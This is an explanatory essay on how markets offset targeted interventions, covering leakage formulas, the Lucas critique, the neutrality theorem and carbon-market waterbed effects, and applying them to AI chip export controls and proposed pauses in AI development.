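# How markets offset targeted interventions, and what this means for steering AI development

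## What displacement and offset are, and how to calculate them

A targeted intervention is a tax, subsidy, rule or refusal that applies to only some of the actors, products, places or inputs in a market. Those it leaves out can still respond, and their responses can undo some, all or more than all of its effect. Sometimes they add to it. Economists have studied these responses mostly in energy, climate and labour markets, under names such as leakage, displacement, crowding out and the rebound effect. The same reasoning is also relevant to attempts to steer AI development by withholding chips, taxing computing or paying for safety research.

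Chicago's ban on thin plastic bags is a small example. In August 2015 the city stopped large stores from handing out plastic bags thinner than 2.25 mils (a mil is a thousandth of an inch). Several big retailers then gave away bags just over the limit, each containing five times as much plastic as the old ones. *Skipping the Bag* (Homonoff, Kao and colleagues, 2021) uses observations of 24,002 shoppers in Chicago and in suburbs without the ban. During the ban, 82% of Chicago customers still used a disposable bag, either thick plastic or paper, and that share did not change when the city repealed the ban in January 2017. A month later Chicago introduced a 7-cent tax on disposable bags of any thickness or material, and the share of customers using one fell by 33 percentage points compared with the ban period. Although a tax is milder than a ban, this one left shoppers and stores far fewer ways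 to avoid it.

### Direct effect, displacement and the offset rate

The direct effect of a measure is the change in the targeted activity before anyone else responds. In Chicago, thin plastic bags disappeared, so the ban fully succeeded by that standard. Displacement is the movement of activity from what a measure covers to what it doesn't, here from thin bags to thick ones and paper. A subsidy instead draws activity into what it covers. What Works Growth's *Understanding crowding out, displacement, and leakage* gives the example of enterprise zones, areas where the government supports business investment. In its example, firms move in from just outside the boundary, and the local economy as a whole gains no jobs.

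Leakage is displacement to uncovered firms or places divided by the reduction among covered ones. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' climate-science panel, calculates carbon leakage the same way, as the rise in emissions outside the countries that take action divided by the fall inside them.

The offset rate is a wider measure: the share of the direct effect that all responses together undo. It generalises the rebound effect from energy economics, which *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2014) defines as the percentage of a forecast energy saving that consumer and market responses cancel. If an efficient air conditioner is forecast to save 10 kWh a year, and people respond to cheaper cooling in ways that use 1 kWh more, the rebound is 10%.

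Suppose a measure directly removes 10 units of some activity. If other people's responses put back 4 units, the offset rate is 40%, a partial offset. If they put back all 10, the rate is 100%, a full offset, and the measure has only moved the activity elsewhere. If they put back 12, the rate is 120%, and the total ends up 2 units higher than it would have been without the measure. Economists call this a backfire. If others instead cut 3 units of their own, the rate is −30%, and their responses amplify the measure.

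An offset rate depends on what is counted, so the same events can look like a partial offset or a backfire. Taylor (2019), in *Bag leakage*, found that local bag bans in California eliminated 40 million pounds of plastic carryout bags but increased purchases of plastic trash bags by 12 million pounds. Shoppers had been lining their bins with the free bags and now had to buy liners. Measured in pounds of plastic, the offset rate is about 30%. But paper bag use also rose by more than 80 million pounds, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Banning Plastic Bags Doesn’t Work as Intended*. If we count all bag material, the increases total about 92 million pounds, and the offset rate is about 230%. Neither figure is enough to judge whether the bans were a good idea, because a pound of paper does different harm from a pound of plastic.

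Gillingham and colleagues add two warnings that also apply in other fields. First, energy use can rise after an efficiency improvement for unrelated reasons, such as economic growth, and that increase is not rebound. Second, the extra use usually makes people better off, so a high offset rate does not by itself count against a policy unless the policy was meant to reduce total use.

### The leakage formula

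In the simplest case, a market responds to a measure through a change in price. Suppose the measure covers only some of the sellers. Let S be the slope of uncovered supply, the number of extra units that uncovered sellers offer when the price rises by 1. Let D be the size of the slope of demand, the number of fewer units that buyers purchase when the price rises by 1.

Covered sellers withdraw one unit. At the old price buyers now want one unit more than sellers offer, so the price goes up. Every increase of 1 closes the gap by S + D, partly because uncovered sellers produce more and partly because buyers make do with less. To close a gap of one unit, the price has to rise by 1/(S + D). Uncovered sellers respond to that rise with S times as many units, which gives

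leakage = S / (S + D).

The total falls by what is left, D/(S + D).

In *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) derive the formula for the world oil market by adding up how every producer and consumer responds to the price. A producer that cannot respond adds zero to the sum. Here the measure holds covered sellers to their lower output, so S contains only uncovered supply. If the measure closes one oil field but lets the owner pump more from another, the other field belongs in S.

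Slopes depend on units, so economists usually work with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in a quantity when a price changes by 1%, and a slope equals the elasticity times the quantity, divided by the price. (Demand elasticities are negative; only their size matters here.)

Suppose a market sells 100 units at a price of 1, and uncovered sellers supply 70 of them. Demand has an elasticity of 0.5, so D is 50. A measure makes covered sellers withdraw 10 of their 30 units. If uncovered supply has an elasticity of 1, S is 70 and leakage is 70/120, or 58%. The price rises by 8.3%, uncovered sellers add 5.8 units, and total sales fall by only 4.2. If uncovered sellers are already running near capacity, so that their supply has an elasticity of 0.1, S is 7 and leakage is 7/57, or 12%. The same measure then reduces total sales by 8.8 units.

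With S and D both positive, leakage is between 0 and 100%. It reaches 100% only if buyers ignore the price or if uncovered sellers can supply any amount at the old price. Prest and colleagues consider both conditions implausible for oil. When supply and demand are about equally elastic, leakage is close to 50%.

Choosing realistic numbers for the formula is harder than doing the algebra. Ivey Energy Centre's *Leakage and Avoided Emissions from Oil and Gas Production* (2022) works through a case in which the owner of an oil deposit in Alberta leaves it in the ground. It assumes a supply elasticity of 0.11 for Alberta, which supplies about 3% of the world's oil, and uses 0.15 for supply from the rest of the world and 0.5 for demand. The weighted average of the supply elasticities is 0.149, so leakage is 0.149/(0.149 + 0.5), or 22.9%. The centre also cites an earlier estimate of 65% for a similar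 project.

Leakage depends heavily on how long the market has to adjust. Drivers cannot replace their cars the week petrol gets more expensive, and the long-run elasticities of petrol demand that Ivey Energy Centre collects are about ten times the short-run ones. Sellers also become more flexible with time. Suppose that, in the market above, the elasticity of uncovered supply rises from 0.1 to 1 over some years, while the demand elasticity doubles from 0.5 to 1. Leakage then rises from 12% to 70/170, or 41%. An evaluation in the first year would make the measure look much more effective than it is in the long run.

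The formula cannot produce a backfire on its own because its maximum is 100%. But an intervention can backfire if the replacement units are more harmful than the units withdrawn. Prest and colleagues account for differences in harm by weighting each barrel of oil by its emissions. The offset rate from replacements equals leakage times the harm of a replacement unit, divided by the harm of a withdrawn unit. With leakage of 58%, replacements twice as harmful give an offset rate of 117%, and replacements half as harmful give 29%. The thick bags in Chicago were more harmful than the bags they replaced, at least by weight of plastic.

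Economies of scale can also push offset above 100%, because uncovered producers' unit costs may fall as they grow. The IPCC reports one model with economies of scale and strategic behaviour among energy-intensive firms, in which carbon leakage ranged from 25% to 130% depending on the assumptions. It adds that other studies point to real-world conditions that make the top of that range unlikely. Economies of scale can also amplify a measure's effect. If covered and uncovered firms share a supplier whose unit costs rise as orders shrink, uncovered firms may cut back too.

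### When buyers withdraw instead of sellers

A measure can also remove demand. *Supply-side environmental policy* (Harstad, 2019) compares cutting supply with cutting demand when one group of countries acts on climate and others do not. If the group supplies less fuel, the price rises and outsiders produce more. If it consumes less, the price falls and outsiders consume more.

In the mirror formula, leakage is the slope of uncovered demand divided by the sum of that slope and the slope of supply. Suppose covered buyers in the same market take 30 of the 100 units and cut their demand by 10. Uncovered buyers take the other 70 units with an elasticity of 0.5, so the slope of their demand is 35. If supply has an elasticity of 1, its slope is 100 and leakage is 35/135, or about 26%. If the elasticity of supply is 0.1, its slope is 10 and leakage is 35/45, or about 78%.

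| Who withdraws 10 units | Elasticity of supply | Change in price | Leakage | Fall in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered sellers | 1 | +8.3% | 58% | 4.2 units |
| Covered sellers | 0.1 | +17.5% | 12% | 8.8 units |
| Covered buyers | 1 | −7.4% | 26% | 7.4 units |
| Covered buyers | 0.1 | −22.2% | 78% | 2.2 units |

Rigid supply makes a measure that removes supply more effective, but it means that a measure that removes demand achieves little. If sellers will produce nearly the same amount at any price, other buyers take whatever one buyer gives up. This also explains why economists recommend acting on both sides when only some countries take part. Holtsmark (2018), in *Supply side climate policy in Norway*, traces the result to work from the 1990s that favoured taxing both production and consumption. If 10 units of supply and 10 of demand are withdrawn from the market above, the price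 does not change.

Crowding out is a fall in one actor's spending on something because another actor spends more on it. It follows from the same arithmetic with the sign changed. Suppose a public agency enters the market and buys 10 units, and the existing buyers have a slope of 50. If supply has an elasticity of 0.1, the existing buyers buy 8.3 fewer units, so the agency's purchase adds under 2 units to the total. With an elasticity of 1, they buy only 3.3 fewer. What Works Growth gives the example of a local agency that hires many IT workers at once and drives up wages for private firms that want the same people. The effect is smaller if more IT workers move to the area. Public spending can also increase private spending, for example when it lowers the risk of investing in a run-down district.

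### Routes of response

A price is only one channel. People affected by a narrow measure have at least seven ways to respond:

- Other sellers produce more, as oil producers do when a competitor's output falls and the price goes up.
- Other places take over the activity, as when the IPCC describes production moving to regions with weaker climate rules or none.
- Other products fill the gap, like the trash bags that Californians bought once the free carryout bags had gone.
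- Other labels cover the old activity, which is relabelling: California's statewide ban let stores offer thicker plastic bags as "reusable", though in practice, according to Office of Sen. Catherine Blakespear's *Ban on Plastic Bags being Provided at Grocery Store Checkouts Takes Effect*, people seldom reused them, and a new law closed that gap on 1 January 2026.
- Other dates absorb the activity, as when Mexico City barred most cars from the road one weekday a week and pollution rose late at night and at weekends relative to weekdays, a pattern that Resources' *Driving Restriction and Air Quality in Mexico City* attributes to drivers changing their hours.
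- New technology serves the same purpose outside the rule, like the "binary trigger" that, as Homonoff and colleagues recount, gun makers devised after the United States banned bump stocks, devices for rapid fire.
- People take more risks once a system has become safer, which economists call risk compensation.

People can offset a measure in several ways at once. In Mexico City, many drivers also bought a second car, and *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City* (Davis, 2008) found more vehicles in circulation and no evidence of cleaner air. People can also respond before a measure takes effect. Oil owners who expect a steeply rising carbon tax have a reason to pump sooner, an effect known as the green paradox (Curuk and Sen, 2018).

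The technology route is covered by the theory of directed technical change, which explains how prices, market size and past knowledge determine which technologies inventors work on. A restriction that makes an input expensive raises the reward for inventing a way to do without it, and the invention remains after the restriction ends. The leakage formula leaves out this effect because it treats the supply and demand curves as fixed.

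### Why comparing covered with uncovered firms misleads

Leakage is hard to observe, so estimates usually come from models of the market. If a well in New Mexico shuts and a producer on another continent pumps half a barrel more in response, nobody can identify that half-barrel in world output, as Prest and colleagues point out.

Difference-in-differences compares the firms that a measure covers (the treated group) with firms that it doesn't cover (the control group), before and after the measure starts. The method assumes that the control group shows what would have happened to the treated group without the measure. In a market this assumption often fails, because the measure changes the price at which control firms sell.

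In the worked example, covered sellers cut output from 30 units to 20, a fall of 33%, while uncovered sellers, with an elasticity of 1, raise theirs by 8.3%. Comparing the two groups gives a gap of nearly 42 percentage points, which overstates the fall among covered sellers and is ten times the true fall in the market, 4.2%. When uncovered sellers replace more of the lost output, this gap widens and makes the measure look more effective, even though total output falls by less.

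In *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects* (2024), Robert Minton of the Federal Reserve Board and Casey Mulligan of the University of Chicago separate three quantities. The gap, which such a comparison measures, is the change among treated firms minus the change among controls. The effect on the treated is the change among treated firms compared with a world in which nobody received the treatment. The scale effect is the change that would follow if every firm in the market received it. The scale effect matters a good deal for AI policy because it corresponds to a limit that binds every competitor at once, while the effect on the treated corresponds to restraint by one firm or country.

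The three can differ in sign. Minton and Mulligan imagine an industry, much like farming, in which some producers become more productive. For example, suppose a new fertiliser raises a farm's harvest by 10%, and demand for the crop has an elasticity of 0.5. If one farm in a thousand uses the fertiliser, the price hardly moves and that farm earns 10% more than its neighbours. If every farm uses it, the price drops by about 17% and every farm earns about 9% less than before. If half of them use it, the price falls by roughly 10%, so farms with the fertiliser earn about what they did at the start and farms without it lose about 10%. Whenever some farms use the fertiliser and others don't, a researcher who compares the two groups finds that users earn 10% more. The researcher could wrongly conclude that farmers' incomes would rise if they all used it.

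The relation among the three quantities is a weighted average:

effect on the treated = s × scale effect + (1 − s) × gap.

In Minton and Mulligan's version, which they derive from demand theory, s is the treated group's share of total spending on the treated and control goods. With half the farms treated, a scale effect of about −10% and a gap of +10% average to zero, as above. The formula also shows why a small pilot does not solve the problem. A small pilot barely changes the price, so the control group is essentially unaffected and the gap equals the effect on the treated. But s is then close to zero, so the result contains almost no information about the scale effect. In a large trial, the effect on the treated is closer to the scale effect, but the controls are also affected and the gap does not change. Minton and Mulligan conclude that in a market without frictions, the comparison may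 provide no information about the scale effect, whatever the size of the trial.

Where distance or other frictions weaken the link between firms, researchers can partly solve this problem by comparing treated firms with controls at several distances and inferring how far the effect spreads. A second partial remedy is to measure the price response. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (Munro, Wager and Xu, 2023) splits the effect of treating people in a market into a direct part, with prices held fixed, and an indirect part caused by the change in price. The indirect part is the shortage or surplus that the treatment creates, divided by how strongly the market corrects a shortage when the price moves, and multiplied by how strongly outcomes depend on the price. For sellers who withdraw one unit, this is 1/(S + D) × S, which is the leakage formula. An ordinary randomised trial measures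 only the direct part. Munro and colleagues propose adding small random price changes, such as varying the fees on an online marketplace, so that the same experiment also measures the elasticities.

Nobody can do that with the world's AI developers. Comparing developers that accept a limit with developers that do not can lead to the same error whenever customers, staff or chips move from one group to the other.

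### Compute, chips and labs

Compute means the chips and computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of the chips are graphics processors or close relatives of them, which do many simple calculations in parallel. The American company Nvidia is the dominant designer, though Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design them. Manufacturing is even more concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all the fast memory used with them. A new chip plant takes years to build, so the supply of chips is rigid for a while and the table above applies. If a developer buys fewer chips, its rivals get most of the ones it gave up, but if a supplier withholds chips, few competitors can step in quickly. Buyers also have time to look for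 substitutes, so we need evidence to judge how export controls on chips have fared.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to fit data. Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A common approximation for language models is six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so training it took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Running a finished model, called inference, takes only about two operations per parameter per token, but every use requires more compute. Developers can also get better answers by letting a model compute for longer before it replies. If a limit counts only training compute, they can therefore partly make up for it by using more compute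 at inference.

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable AI models. Other developers can partly catch up by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This takes much less compute than developing the stronger model did.

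## The view that markets undo narrow interventions

The most pessimistic view of targeted interventions is that a narrow measure changes who does something but not how much of it gets done. If people want the thing as much as before, and a supplier the measure doesn't cover can provide it about as quickly and cheaply, customers switch and the total hardly changes. This is the extreme case of the leakage formula, S/(S + D), where S is very large or D is close to zero. People who hold this view conclude that a measure works only if it covers everyone or reduces demand.

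The same pessimism extends to responses that do not work through prices. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers of safer cars took more risks, which cancelled the expected saving in lives. Such arguments rest on the idea that when a policy gets in the way of people's plans, they adjust until they are roughly back where they wanted to be. Economists have made this idea precise in the Lucas critique and the neutrality theorem.

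### The Lucas critique

In the 1970s economists used large statistical models, fitted to past data, to predict what a new policy would do. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Robert Lucas (1976) objected that the relationships in such a model come from people's decisions, which depend on what people expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, so it changes the relationships. A model can therefore forecast the next few months well and still be useless for comparing policies.

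One of his examples is inflation. Suppose producers see the price of their own product immediately but learn the general price level only later. When prices rise faster than producers expected, they mistake part of the rise for extra demand for their own product and make more. Output is then above normal by k × (inflation − expected inflation), where k is a constant. If inflation has averaged 2% for years, an economist will find that output was higher in the occasional years when inflation reached 6%, and may recommend 6% every year. But once producers expect 6%, the term in brackets is zero and output returns to normal. The offset rate is 100%, even though the economist measured the old relation correctly.

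In another of Lucas's examples, re-planning by firms strengthens a policy's immediate effect. An investment tax credit refunds part of what firms spend on equipment. The standard estimates of its effect treated every credit as permanent, but firms that expect a credit to end soon have a stronger reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that investment would rise by about 4.5 times the standard estimate if the credit typically lasted one year after five years without it, and by about 7 times if it came and went constantly. The gain over a decade would be smaller, because firms would bring some of that investment forward from other years. The critique is therefore a reason to distrust predictions based on behaviour under an earlier policy, but those predictions could be either too high or too low.

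Lucas also thought that outsiders can predict people's responses only when a policy follows a stable rule that everyone understands. Few measures aimed at AI meet that condition, since most are new and governments keep revising them. When a measure doesn't meet it, the critique undermines confident forecasts that markets will fully offset the measure as much as confident forecasts that it will succeed.

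### The neutrality theorem

The neutrality theorem predicts the direction of the response. It concerns public goods, such as clean air or published research, which benefit everyone regardless of who pays for them. *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution* (Warr, 1983) proved it for goods that individuals fund voluntarily, and *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) generalised it.

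Suppose a donor has 100 and wants to maximise ln(own consumption) + ln(public good). The marginal value of each is 1 divided by its amount, so the donor makes the two amounts equal by keeping 50 and giving 50. If the government first taxes the donor 20 and spends the money on the same good, the donor has 80 left and the good has 20 before any gift. The donor then gives 30, which again makes both amounts 50. The gift falls by exactly the amount of the tax, so total spending on the good doesn't change.

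If outsiders provide the 20 instead, the donor still has 100 and gives 40, so the total rises to 60. The offset rate is 50% because the donor is in effect 20 better off and spends half of that on extra consumption.

Outside money raises the total by less when there are more donors. With n such donors, each with 100, the total is (100n + outside money)/(n + 1). Nine donors give 10 each, for a total of 90. If outsiders add 20, each donor cuts back to 8 and the total rises only to 92, an offset rate of 90%. With 99 donors, the rate is 99%.

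Warr's original result was that moving income between donors does not change the total they give. For example, two donors with incomes of 100 might each give 33.3, for a total of 66.7. If the government moves 20 from one to the other, their gifts become 13.3 and 53.3, and the total stays the same. This happens because each donor balances private spending against the total amount of the public good, so private spending depends only on that total (and on prices, which stay fixed). When all the donors' budgets are added up, individual incomes appear only as a sum. A transfer does not change that sum, so it does not change the total given. The result holds even if the donors have quite different tastes, with some valuing the good much more than others.

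Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, relate this to Ricardian equivalence, the theory that households save a tax cut because they expect to pay for it later. They also list applications beyond charity, including military alliances and global environmental problems, where the donors are countries and one country's effort gives the others a reason to do less.

Full neutrality depends on strict conditions:

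- The contributors themselves pay the tax. Money from anyone else adds something, as the outsiders' 20 did.
- Nobody loses more than they were giving, so that all the contributors remain contributors. If the government moves 50 between the two donors instead of 20, the poorer one stops giving, the richer one gives 75, and the total rises from 66.7 to 75.
- Donors care only about the total, and not about who provides it.
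- Relative prices stay the same. Faias and colleagues describe later models in which government purchases change the prices of other goods, and neutrality fails.

Donors can cancel the effect of a government transfer even when they support different causes. Faias and colleagues give an example in which one person supports cause A, a second supports A and B, and a third supports only B. If the government moves income from the first person to the third, the first gives less to A and the third gives more to B. The second then shifts money from B to A, and both totals stay the same. Long enough chains of this kind would make almost any transfer ineffective. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Kyle Bagwell took this as a sign that something was wrong with the theory. As Andreoni summarises their argument, the theory predicts far more neutrality than is credible. Andreoni adds that it also implies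 that only a tiny fraction of people in a large economy would give anything, which does not fit organisations like the American Red Cross.

### The warm-glow reply

Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, rejects the condition that donors care only about the total. People also give because they enjoy it, want to avoid guilt or want prestige, and he calls this private benefit a warm glow. Paying a tax doesn't provide it, so taxed donors don't treat government spending as a perfect replacement for their own gifts.

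We can add warm glow to the example by giving the donor's utility a third term, ln(own gift). The donor then gives 66.7 before the tax. After the tax of 20, the gift falls to 50.6 and the total rises to 70.6. The offset rate is 81%, so in this case only about a fifth of the government's money adds to the total.

| Who pays the extra 20 | Total before | Gifts after | Total after | Offset rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
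| One donor, through a tax | 50 | 30 | 50 | 100% |
| Outsiders, with one donor | 50 | 40 | 60 | 50% |
| Outsiders, with nine donors | 90 | 72 | 92 | 90% |
| One donor with a warm glow, through a tax | 66.7 | 50.6 | 70.6 | 81% |

A laboratory experiment, *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, gives the theorem some support. When the experimenters unexpectedly moved income between members of a group, the group's total contributions did not change, but individuals adjusted their gifts by less than the theory predicts. The total can still stay the same because people who lose income cut their gifts too little and people who gain income raise theirs too little, and the two errors cancel. If every donor were taxed, they would all cut their gifts by too little to offset the tax, and the total would go up.

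Offset can also exceed 100% in models of this kind. Barbieri and Malueg show that when donors have private information about their own circumstances, a dollar of public spending can reduce private gifts by less than a dollar, exactly a dollar, or more than a dollar.

### How AI executives and researchers make the argument

Applied to AI, the claim is that if one lab or country holds back, a rival takes its place. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a particularly strong version in *The future of AI is already written*. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides, and that bans and subsidies "only delay the inevitable".

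Much of their evidence is about simultaneous invention. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also estimate, from Nvidia's revenue, that enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. They add examples of failed restrictions. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years.

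They expect AI to be especially hard to restrain because it could raise productivity in nearly every kind of work, so a country that refused it would quickly fall behind. In the leakage formula, this suggests that D is small. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a reason to think that S is large. He describes the recipe for powerful AI, combining data with computing power, as extremely simple. He writes that if one company does not build it, others will do so "nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

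In December 2026 Amodei said that the United States should not pause AI development alone. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. He thought the chances of China agreeing were "very low" but wanted to try anyway, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Three months earlier, several heads of American AI companies had called for a slowdown under the slogan "Pacing the Frontier". China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that such an agreement could be harder to reach than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. If the expert is right and only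 comprehensive measures work, very few attempts to steer AI development would succeed.

All these executives run companies that would lose money by holding back alone, and the Mechanize essay ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs at the company. These interests are a reason to want evidence of replacement beyond the executives' word, though they don't make the argument wrong. Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, mocks the Mechanize position as "technocalvinism" and argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can choose to develop some technologies faster than others.

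### What the argument needs

The offset can be nearly complete only if there are many possible developers and no good alternative to AI. Barnett and colleagues accept that countries have managed to restrain nuclear power, and they explain this by the availability of coal, gas and other sources of energy. Alternative suppliers of the same product increase leakage by making S large, but alternatives to the product reduce it by making D large. The effect of the restrictions also depends on what we count, because they reduced nuclear power much more than they reduced total energy use.

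Simultaneous invention is good evidence that one inventor can replace another once the prerequisites are widely available, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when a measure makes a prerequisite scarce. The GPT-4 example suggests that the supply of computing power determined when such a model could appear. If so, restricting that supply could change the timing.

Whether markets fully offset a restriction also depends on the time horizon. Barnett and colleagues concede that restrictions can cause delays. A five-year delay doesn't affect whether machines will eventually do all human work, so by that measure the offset is complete. But someone who wants five more years to make AI systems safe would count the same delay as a success.

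A unilateral pause could backfire even if rivals replaced only part of the paused work, because their AI could do more harm per unit than the AI it replaces, as with thick bags in Chicago. The case against pausing alone would then depend on both how much work rivals add and how much more dangerous that work is.

Amodei makes an exception for chips. He wants democracies to deny authoritarian countries chips and chipmaking machines, and to use the time gained to build AI more carefully, under a common legal framework that restrains competition among their own companies. This is consistent with the rest of his argument, because a country that loses its supplier of advanced chips cannot quickly find or build another. He thinks the advantage would last a few years at most, until those countries make their own chips. Some critics of the controls expect a shorter one, because the controls encourage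 China to develop its chip industry faster.

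## The view that offsets are partial and can be reduced by design

The leakage formula gives a full offset only at extreme values, which few markets reach. Most estimates of carbon leakage, for example, are well below 100%. On this view, the offset rate must be estimated for each measure. Governments can also lower it by changing which firms, inputs and places a measure covers, because people's responses depend on that coverage.

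### Marshall's rules of derived demand

Many targeted measures act on an input in order to affect what people make with it. Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), called the demand for an input "derived": builders hire plasterers only because people want houses. He worked out when a group like the plasterers could push its wages up a long way by withholding labour. Demand for an input responds little to its price when:

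- few other inputs can replace it
- the supply of those other inputs is inelastic
- demand for the final product is inelastic
- the input makes up a small share of total costs.

John Hicks later combined these conditions in a formula, as *The Elasticity Of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution, And Product Demand* (2006) recounts. If users can buy any amount of the other inputs at the current price, it reduces to

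elasticity of demand for the input = (1 − c) × r + c × f.

Here c is the input's share of costs, and f is the elasticity of demand for the final product. Ease of replacement, r, is the percentage by which users raise the ratio of other inputs to this one when its relative price rises by 1%. Suppose a tax makes an input 10% more expensive, with c = 0.2, r = 0.5 and f = 1. Users replace 4% of the input with other inputs. The final product also becomes 2% more expensive, so they sell 2% less of it and need 2% less of the input, which brings the total reduction in their use of the input to 6%.

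The size of the offset depends on the government's aim. If it wants users to keep buying the input and pay the tax, or obey safety conditions that come with the input, displacement is the 6% that they stop buying, and all four of Marshall's conditions make it smaller. If it wants less of the final product, it would hope for output to fall by 6%, in step with the input. Output falls by only 2%, so replacement has offset two thirds of the effect. With r = 0.1, use of the input falls by 2.8% and the offset rate is 29%.

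| Condition | If the aim is to tax or regulate the input | If the aim is less of the final product |
|---|---|---|
| Few substitutes | Fewer users leave | Lower offset |
| Inelastic supply of alternatives | Fewer users leave | Lower offset, if users buy more of the alternatives overall |
| Inelastic demand for the final product | Fewer users leave | Higher offset |
| Small share of costs | Fewer users leave, if f is larger than r | Higher offset |

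The two aims conflict when customers will pay almost any price for the final product. Its makers can afford to keep buying a taxed input, but they can also afford expensive ways around a shortage.

The proviso about small cost shares comes from Hicks, and *The Importance of Being Unimportant* (Peirson, 1988) explains it. A small share protects plasterers because a higher wage barely changes the price of a house, but builders can still switch to plasterboard. If builders can replace plasterers more easily than buyers can give up new houses, a smaller share makes demand for plasterers more elastic. With r = 2 and f = 1, the elasticity is 1.5 when plasterers account for half of costs and 1.8 when they account for a fifth.

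### Leakage and the waterbed effect

A measure can also lose its effect because of another policy. In a cap-and-trade system, such as the European Union's, the authorities issue a limited number of emission permits, which firms can trade. If a Dutch power plant closes, its owner no longer needs the plant's permits, and the permit price falls until other firms buy them. If the cap is fixed, total emissions stay the same. Economists call this the waterbed effect.

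Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2025), in *Overlapping Climate Policies*, separate the waterbed effect from leakage inside the system. When Dutch plants produce less, Dutch customers import electricity, and plants in neighbouring countries emit more. L is this increase as a share of the Dutch cut, before the permit price has changed. What remains, 1 − L, is the fall in demand for permits across the whole system. W is the share of that fall which other firms take up as permits become cheaper. It follows that

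change in total emissions = (1 − L) × (1 − W) × change in the member's own emissions.

The offset rate is therefore 1 − (1 − L)(1 − W). Adding L and W would overstate it, because the waterbed effect applies only to the reduction that remains after leakage.

If the supply of permits responds to their price, W is the elasticity of demand for permits divided by the sum of the demand and supply elasticities. This formula applies when buyers withdraw, and it mirrors the one for sellers who withdraw. A fixed cap has a supply elasticity of zero, so W is 100%. A carbon tax lets firms emit any amount at a set price, so W is zero.

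The EU's system has been somewhere between the two since a 2018 reform, which cancels some permits when firms have saved up a large surplus. In a 2020 working paper, Perino and colleagues estimated W at 21% for cuts made that year. They expected it to reach 53% in 2025 and 100% in 2030, when they assumed the cancellations would end.

Earlier studies put L at 85% for a planned Dutch carbon price floor, a minimum price on power plants' emissions. If Dutch plants emit 100 tonnes less, plants in neighbouring countries emit 85 tonnes more. Other firms emit 21% of the remaining 15 tonnes, or about 3, so total emissions fall by only about 12 tonnes.

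| Measure | L | W | Offset rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch price floor, 2020 | 85% | 21% | 88% |
| Price floor in the Benelux countries, France and Germany, 2020 | 61% | 21% | 69% |
| The same regional floor, 2025 | 61% | 53% | 82% |
| German coal phase-out, 2020 | 55% | 21% | 64% |
| German support for renewables, 2020 | −50% | 21% | −19% |

Some of these figures come close to what pessimists would predict, especially for a small country with good connections to its neighbours. But they also differ a great deal within one market, so the choice of measure matters. German renewables have negative leakage because extra wind and solar power lowers the price of electricity, and foreign coal and gas plants then produce less too. (The direct effect here counts only the cut at German plants.)

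The waterbed effect also depends on timing. If a government announces a cut many years ahead, firms expect cheaper permits later and save fewer now. The surplus then shrinks, so the EU cancels fewer permits, and the waterbed effect can exceed 100%.

### Ways to lower the offset, and what they cost

Wider coverage is the most direct remedy, because it leaves fewer sellers free to respond. In the earlier worked example, leakage falls from 58% to 44% if the measure covers sellers of 60 of the 100 units instead of 30. The difficulty is mostly political. Each new member has to accept higher prices at home, while firms that stay outside profit from the members' restraint, so early members may have to either pay others to join or settle for a weaker rule.

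A border adjustment charges importers what domestic producers pay for the same harm, and sometimes refunds the charge on exports. Perino and colleagues cite one estimate of 65–75% leakage for a Californian carbon price that exempts producers in other states, and another of 9% for a version with a border adjustment. The estimates come from different studies, so the adjustment may not explain the whole gap. The 9% estimate also assumes that California can prevent "resource shuffling", in which suppliers send their clean power to California and sell their dirty power elsewhere. To set the charge, officials have to know how producers abroad made each good, and trading partners may retaliate. The charge also doesn't cover what foreign firms sell in other markets.

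Leakage is also lower if firms can comply without producing less. Perino and colleagues give an example in which imports have a fifth of the market and are twice as dirty as domestic goods. An order to cut domestic production has 133% leakage, so it raises total emissions. A carbon price has 60% leakage, because domestic firms respond partly by emitting less per unit.

Output rebates take this further by returning the tax revenue to covered firms in proportion to how much they produce. Suppose an industry emits 1 tonne per unit on average, the tax is 20 per tonne, and each firm gets back 20 per unit. An average firm's costs don't rise, so it keeps its customers, but it still saves 4 per unit if it cuts its emissions to 0.8 tonnes. The drawbacks are that the government gives up the revenue and that buyers don't face a higher price that would lead them to consume less.

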